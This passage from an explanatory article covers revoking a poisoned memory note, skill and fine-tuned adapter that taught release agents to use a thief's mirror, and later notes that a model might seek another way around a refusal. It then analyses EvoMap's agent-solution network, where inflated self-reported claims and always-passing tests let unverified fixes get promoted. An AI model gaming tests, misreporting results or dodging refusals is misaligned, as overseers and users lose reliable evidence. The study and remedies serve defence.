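   │  ├─ copy in the second agent
   │  └─ edited copy in another team's collection
   └─ 60 logged runs that used the note or the skill
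      └─ adapter, trained on these and 340 other runs
```

The owner should first cancel the publishing credential, because the thief may have it, and then check every version released since June. Each branch then needs different treatment.

The skill is the easiest to withdraw. The owner deletes version 1.4, restores an earlier one and searches for other files with the same hash. This finds the second agent's copy but not the other team's, which has a different hash because it was edited. To find that one, the owner needs a record of who took the skill. The owner can't delete copies outside the company, and can only publish a signed withdrawal notice and hope that other harnesses check it.

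Deleting the mirror note from the memory store still leaves the summary of twelve lessons, which may give the same advice in other words. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory that several agents share, explains that a system can't tell from an entry's text whether someone has revoked one of its sources. Its entries therefore include references to their parents, which the owner could use to find everything derived from the mirror note.

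If each entry helps to produce five others, a bad entry will have 155 descendants after three generations, most of them probably harmless. It makes sense to immediately stop agents from using any of them to justify sensitive actions, and then check them one by one. The owner can rebuild the summary from the logs behind the other eleven lessons, if those logs still exist.

Munirathinam found that in Cognee, an outside program couldn't even delete the mirror note on its own, because the public interface for adding memories doesn't reveal their identifiers.

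The owner should also keep a record of the deletion. MemLineage adds a "tombstone" to its log to record which entry was deleted and why, and leaves the original log line in place. Since that line is only a hash, the owner can erase the harmful text and still show later that the entry existed.

A shared memory store also needs rules about who can withdraw an item, or an attacker could remove good advice by reporting it. In PerMIT, the system designed by Jiang, Bai and colleagues, an item becomes available without further checks once enough users have confirmed it. A single valid rejection prevents this and flags the item, and a panel of later users decides whether to remove it. Until then, anyone who personally confirms the item can use it. Waiting for a panel is reasonable for disputed advice but too slow for a known thief's address, which each owner should block immediately.

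The adapter is the hardest to correct, because deleting the 60 bad runs doesn't change weights already trained on them. The owner can detach the adapter and train a new one on the other 340 runs. Using provenance to choose which runs to leave out is better than searching for the word "mirror", because a habit can pass through data that show no sign of it, as Dang and colleagues found. If the training changed the whole model instead of an adapter, the owner has to go back to a copy from before the bad runs and redo everything since without them. Any other model trained on this one's outputs also needs checking.

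The owner could instead train the existing model to avoid the mirror, which may be much cheaper. But only tests can show whether the old behaviour has gone, and they can't rule out rare failures. If retraining costs too much, the harness can block the mirror's address whatever the model has learned. The model might still try another way around a refusal, so the owner should also limit publishing to the official registry.

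## EvoMap, a public network for sharing agent solutions

The owner of the release agents can ask Ana about her skill and look up the runs behind it. But on a public network, the sender and receiver are usually strangers, so the network has to provide the evidence that a solution works. EvoMap, a network run by a company of the same name, tries to provide that evidence automatically.

When an agent fixes a recurring fault, such as a login failure or a memory overflow, the fix is often lost when the session ends, and other agents have to discover it again. In an EvoMap press release, the company's founder, Haoyang Zhang, describes these as solved problems "that never become reusable". The company argues that existing protocols connect agents to tools or to each other, but don't let one agent inherit what another has learned. Its protocol, GEP, is meant to make this possible. EvoMap expands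 the name as Genome Evolution Protocol, while Wang and colleagues, who compared strategy genes with longer skills, call it the Gene Evolution Protocol.

EvoMap says its *Genome Evolution Protocol (GEP)* lets agents inherit solutions across GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Llama and custom models. Any of these models can read the shared text and code, but some may benefit more than others, as with skills and memories.

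### Following one fix through the network

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, use the example of a program that stops with a timeout error because it waits too long for an outside service. An agent first looks for a solution in its local store and then on the Hub, EvoMap's central server. If it finds none, it has to work one out. The result can have three parts, shown here in simplified form with invented numbers:

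```
Gene (the strategy)
  use when:    a timeout error occurs
  strategy:    inspect the asynchronous calls to find the cause
  limits:      do not modify .git
  test:        npm test

Capsule (the concrete fix)
  trigger:     the error trace from this timeout
  content:     patch that replaces a blocking call with an asynchronous one
  claims:      confidence 0.9, 4 successes in a row, 2 files, 30 lines

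EvolutionEvent (the record)
  intent:      repair
  based on:    the Gene above
  outcome:     test passed, Capsule saved
```

The Gene covers a class of problems, while the Capsule solves one of them. The fix then goes through these steps:

1. **Local test.** Evolver, the software on the agent's side, runs the Gene's test commands and undoes the change if any of them fails. According to *Protocol Overview*, the commands must start with `node`, `npm` or `npx`, and each has 180 seconds to finish.
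2. **Publication.** The agent sends the Gene and Capsule to the Hub together. EvoMap's *Ecosystem* describes the EvolutionEvent as optional, with a bonus to the score for including it.
3. **Promotion.** The Hub rejects close copies of existing items. It hides the rest as "candidates" until they score at least 25 out of 100 and meet several other conditions.
4. **Reuse.** Another agent that hits the same error can find and download the Capsule. In the import procedure that EvoMap's *Evolver* (2026) describes, outside items wait in a separate area until the operator marks them as validated.
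5. **Feedback.** Agents can report how the fix worked, and the publisher can withdraw it, as EvoMap explains in its guide for language models.

Every item's identifier is a hash of its contents, which EvoMap calls tamper-proof. The hash doesn't show whether the fix works, so other agents have to rely on the tests and the score.

### How the Hub calculates the score

EvoMap ranks items by the Global Desirability Index (GDI):

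```
GDI = 100 × (0.35 intrinsic + 0.30 usage + 0.20 social + 0.15 freshness)
```

Each part lies between 0 and 1. Usage covers downloads and successful runs, social covers votes and reviews, and freshness falls when nobody uses the item. Intrinsic quality is the average of six numbers:

```
intrinsic = average of:
  confidence                             (at most 1)
  successes in a row / 10                (at most 1)
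  1 − files changed × lines changed / 1,000   (at least 0)
  number of trigger conditions / 5       (at most 1)
  characters in the summary / 200        (at most 1)
  publisher's reputation / 100           (at most 1)
```

The publisher reports the first five. The sixth depends on how the publisher's earlier items performed, but a new agent starts with a reputation of 50.

The invented timeout fix has three trigger conditions and a 140-character summary, so its score under the formula is (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.94 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 6, or about 0.67. That contributes 23.6 points to its GDI. If the fix is brand new, freshness can add up to 15 more points, so its GDI can be well above 25 before anyone else has tried it.

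EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* lists further conditions for promotion: an intrinsic score of at least 0.4, confidence of at least 0.5, at least one success, a reputation of at least 30, and no majority of failed validations. However, the publisher supplies the confidence and the success count, and every new agent starts with enough reputation. An item that nobody has validated presumably meets the last condition too.

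### A score with almost no users behind it

Ye and colleagues collected data from the network between 11 February and 30 March 2026. They found 128,054 agents, 799,389 Genes and 792,481 Capsules. Of these items, 98 per cent had no downloads, 99 per cent had no votes, and 73 per cent were less than 30 days old when collected.

With so little data on usage and votes, and with most items of similar age, the intrinsic part is the main thing that differs between them. Ye and colleagues estimated the weights from the Hub's actual scores:

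| Part | Official weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Usage | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Social | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Freshness | 0.15 | 0.10 |

They conclude that the score departs from its documentation and relies too much on intrinsic quality. The second claim is well supported, but the first is weaker, because the weight of intrinsic quality is exactly as documented and the researchers note that sparse data make the social and freshness weights hard to estimate. Even with a perfectly accurate published formula, the score could still rely too much on intrinsic quality, because nearly all items have the same empty entries for usage and votes.

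According to EvoMap's documentation, reuse and votes are supposed to correct a biased score later, for example by raising it if it underrates a good Capsule. But no agent has downloaded 98 per cent of Capsules, so this correction never starts for them.

Reuse is low partly because many solutions are too specific. When Ye and colleagues grouped items by topic, 59 per cent didn't fit into any group. Even within groups of similar items, agents had downloaded only 0.31 per cent on average. Of the items they did download, 92.8 per cent were older than at least nine-tenths of the other items in their group. Older items had more time to attract downloads, so this doesn't prove that agents prefer them, but it suggests that a better fix published later may have trouble displacing the first one. Users on an online forum also complained that the Hub was often down.

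The rewards also encourage publishing. An agent earns 20 credits when the Hub promotes one of its items, but only 2 credits per download if the item scores between 21 and 40. The top tenth of agents accounted for 82.1 per cent of promoted items. Some forum posts described how to farm credits with pairs of agents.

EvoMap has defences against this. If a new item is fairly similar to the same author's earlier ones, the Hub withholds the 20 credits, and publishers with a poor record pay higher fees. But EvoMap considers it healthy for 70 to 90 per cent of items to be promoted, and Ye and colleagues measured a rate of 75 per cent.

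### What better claims can buy

To find out how much a publisher could gain by lying, Ye and colleagues registered new agents and published Capsules with different claims. They tested each set of claims 30 times. The text came from abstracts of academic papers, so it fixed nothing, and the researchers labelled the items as tests. These are some of the results:

| Claims | Confidence | Successes in a row | Files × lines | GDI | Percentile among promoted Capsules |
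|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Worst" | 0.10 | 0 | 8 × 300 | 23.9 | 2nd |
| "Median" | 0.93 | 323 | 2 × 30 | 38.6 | 65th |
| "Median", but with a shorter streak | 0.93 | 4 | 2 × 30 | 35.4 | 47th |
| "Optimal" | 0.99 | 10 | 1 × 5 | 40.2 | 75th |

In the main comparison, changing only the claims from "median" to "optimal" raised the score from 38.6 to 40.2. This understates the possible gain, because the "median" claims include 323 successes in a row, while the middle value in the paper's own breakdown is 4. With a streak of 4, the score was 35.4, so a typical publisher could gain nearly 5 points and overtake more than a quarter of promoted Capsules.

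The "optimal" claims weren't the best possible either. The "median" claims with five trigger conditions instead of three scored 40.3, because the Hub kept rewarding streaks longer than ten, which the published formula doesn't do. The formula also predicts an intrinsic score of 0.91 for the "optimal" claims, but the Hub gave 0.65, so the real calculation seems to differ from the documented one.

The reported size of the change affected the score most. When the researchers kept the other optimal claims but reported a change of 8 files and 300 lines, the score dropped from 40.2 to 36.0. The Hub can't reliably check the reported size, because agents don't have to upload their code history.

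In all the configurations, everything except intrinsic quality contributed about 17.5 points, so a new item needed an intrinsic score of only about 0.21 to reach 25. The real requirement may be somewhat higher, because EvoMap applies the threshold to a cautious lower estimate of the score. The separate minimum of 0.4 should have been harder to meet, and under that rule the Hub should not have promoted items with the "worst" claims at all. Yet Ye and colleagues say they read the scores after promotion. Either the Hub wasn't enforcing its published conditions or some of these items were still candidates.

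The more serious result is that text with no fix in it could score as well as a typical promoted Capsule. The experiment doesn't measure how many publishers lie. Only six promoted Capsules had all the "optimal" claims, and a publisher who reports changing five lines in one file may be telling the truth.

### Tests that pass without the fix

A reliable score would matter less if every Gene came with a good test. Ye and colleagues checked the tests in two stages. They first searched for commands that always succeed, such as printing "ok", asking for the version of Node.js (the program that runs the tests), or asserting that true is true. They classed a Gene's tests as trivial if all its commands were of this kind.

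They ran the remaining tests in an empty sandbox, an isolated environment that had Node.js but not the Capsule. A test for the timeout fix may be a real test if it fails there, but if it passes, it can't be testing the fix, because the sandbox doesn't contain it.

| Tests in the Gene | Share of Genes |
|---|---|
| None | 66.0% |
| Trivial, found by searching for known patterns | 16.0% |
| Trivial, found in the empty sandbox | 2.2% |
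| Possibly real | 15.8% |

The last figure is an upper limit. A command such as `npm test` fails in an empty folder because there is no project to test, so it would count as possibly real even if the project's tests checked nothing. The search for known patterns was also deliberately cautious, which makes a higher true share of trivial tests more likely.

According to the paper's abstract, over 84 per cent of approved assets avoided quality checks by using vacuous tests. That figure covers only Genes, and it combines the 66.0 per cent that had no tests with the 18.2 per cent that had only trivial ones. Among the Genes with tests, just over half had only trivial ones.

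This distinction matters for judging the publishers' motives. Someone who writes a test that always passes may be trying to get around a requirement, while someone who leaves the test out may have published something that a Node.js command can't easily check, such as a way to write product descriptions. Much of the unused material on the network was for generating content of this sort. However, *Protocol Overview* lists tests as a required part of a Gene, so the Hub either accepted incomplete Genes or treated an empty list as sufficient.

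Ye and colleagues don't give separate figures for the Genes behind the Capsules that agents downloaded. If those Genes had better tests, the overall figures would overstate the risk to users. They also didn't look for malicious code, which other researchers have found in a small share of skills elsewhere.

### An audit trail with 95 entries

For each fix, an EvolutionEvent is supposed to record what the agent was trying to do, which Genes it used, how much it changed and whether the result passed. Each event can also refer to an earlier one, so a reader can trace a solution back through its revisions. Ye and colleagues collected only 95 EvolutionEvents, about one for every 8,300 Capsules.

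The other agents may still have kept records, because Evolver writes events to a file on the agent's own machine and publishing them is optional. The Hub's data also have a field for events attached to other items, so there may be more events than the 95 separate entries. A Capsule also includes the name of the Gene it came from, so that link is preserved even without an event.

Still, a stranger who downloads the timeout fix usually can't see what the agent tried first, or whether the fix is a revision of something that failed. The private file doesn't help much, because the publisher can change or delete it. If the fix later proves harmful, people can't rely on the public events to find the versions that other agents derived from it. EvoMap's small bonus for including an event evidently wasn't enough to get publishers to include one, and requiring events might work better.

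### What the 97 per cent counts

Ye and colleagues also report a result that seems to favour EvoMap. Agents "reused" 97 per cent of the Capsules they downloaded, which the researchers take to mean that an agent successfully applied the Capsule to a problem on its own machine. If so, agents would have trouble finding solutions on the network, but the ones they found would almost always work.

The number comes from the Hub's own counters, which EvoMap's *Market Data Explained* defines. `callCount` goes up every time an agent downloads an item, while `reuseCount` goes up only the first time a particular agent downloads it. Neither depends on what the agent does next. Under these definitions, we should expect a figure close to 100 per cent even if none of the downloaded Capsules fixed anything.

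The same caution applies to high download counts. Downloaded items that belonged to a topic group averaged 648 calls each. EvoMap gives the example of an agent that requests the same Capsule every minute, which would produce 1,440 calls in a day. The Hub's score also reflects successful runs, so EvoMap may have better evidence of usefulness than the 97 per cent figure.

### EvoMap's own benchmark

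The best evidence that a Gene can help another model comes from EvoMap's research lab. The lab's *LongWoF-Bench* (2026) has 778 automatically checked tasks, such as writing software or applying a complicated set of rules. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task, received feedback from the checker when it failed, and tried again until it passed or ran out of attempts. It passed 252 tasks, and the researchers turned each successful run into a Gene.

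Seven models then attempted those 252 tasks. On average, they passed 41.0 per cent without help, 51.2 per cent with a skill and 62.9 per cent with a Gene. Every model, including those from other companies, passed more tasks with a Gene than with a skill.

This is a real transfer between models, but under very favourable conditions. Each model received a Gene made from the same task it was attempting, and Opus had used the checker's feedback to learn what to write, so a Gene could contain corrections for the exact mistakes the checker would penalise. On the public network, an agent has to search more than a million items for a solution to a similar problem, which is seldom identical to its own. Each model also attempted each task only once under each condition.

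For the other 526 tasks, where Opus never passed, the researchers wrote Genes from reference material instead. The results reversed:

| Model | Skill, 252 tasks | Gene from a verified run | Skill, 526 tasks | Gene from reference material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.9% | 79.4% | 28.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.1% | 72.2% | 26.9% | 15.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 50.4% | 63.5% | 24.0% | 16.6% |
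| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 31.8% | 43.2% | 10.3% | 7.0% |

The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty, so verification may not be the only cause. But if EvoMap's researchers are right that a Gene's value depends on a verified run, the missing tests on the network matter more. At most 15.8 per cent of the Genes that Ye and colleagues examined had a test that could have verified a run.

### Changes since the study, and possible remedies

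EvoMap doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the study, but its software now has other agents check published items. By August 2026, every copy of Evolver connected to the Hub acted as a validator by default. It regularly fetched a few items, ran their test commands in a sandbox and reported the results, in return for credits and reputation. EvoMap doesn't say when it introduced this check, so it may not be a response to the study.

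Validators run the publisher's own test commands, so they can catch a publisher who claims that a failing test passed, but they can't do much about a bad test. If the timeout fix's only test prints "ok", every validator will see "ok" whether or not the fix works. Since registration is open, someone with many agents might also influence the verdict on their own items.

Other changes make outside checks harder. EvoMap distributes the core of Evolver as obfuscated code, which is hard to read, and plans to replace its open-source licence with a more restrictive one. It says this is to protect its work after another project copied its design. *LongWoF-Bench* mentions a "GDIv2", which suggests that the score has changed too, though it isn't clear how.

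The network has grown to over 357,000 agents and 4.81 million items, according to *RSI离我们有多远？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. That is about three times as many items as in March. The share of items that agents use may have risen or fallen since then.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the Hub check file changes with Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. The Hub would then count the changed files and lines itself, replacing the publisher's count, which was the claim that affected scores most. Some publishers would object to sharing private code, so the Hub might need to accept less evidence from them and rank their items lower.

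The researchers' second suggestion is to run the tests instead of trusting the publisher's report. EvoMap's validators do part of this already. The empty sandbox offers a way to do it better:

| Without the Capsule | With the Capsule | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Test fails | Test passes | Accept it as evidence |
| Test passes | Test passes | Reject the test as trivial |
| Test fails | Test fails | Reject the fix, or find out what the sandbox lacks |

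To test the timeout fix, the sandbox would need a copy of the faulty program and a slow imitation of the outside service. The test should fail with the old code and pass with the patch. Preparing this takes more work than using an empty folder, but it rules out tests that fail only because there is no project to run. The receiving agent should still repeat the test in its own setup.

### A safety score that popularity can't replace

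Rotifer Protocol, another system for sharing agent capabilities as "genes", treats safety as a separate condition. According to Rotifer Protocol's *Gene Standard*, a gene needs a fitness score *F* of at least 0.3 and a safety score *V* of at least 0.7:

```
admit a gene only if  F ≥ 0.3  and  V ≥ 0.7
```

Fitness combines performance, reliability and efficiency by multiplication, so a very low value for any one of them lowers the whole score. Safety is scored separately, and a gene with a safety score of 0.6 is inadmissible even if its fitness is excellent. EvoMap also requires several conditions at once for promotion, but a safety score is not among those it lists.

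The rule depends on an accurate measurement of *V*, because a publisher who could choose that number could easily pass. Rotifer relies less on claims for at least one property. When a developer compiles a gene, the software determines how much of it runs as sandboxed code. Version 0.29.0, released on 21 October, also tightened the import checks so that the software refuses incomplete collections of genes (Rotifer Protocol, 2026).

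These controls suit programs better than written advice. A gene that contains only prompts or metadata has no code to run in the sandbox, and Rotifer scores it on its metadata alone. This would apply to the written steps of the release skill, so their owner would still have to test them in an agent.
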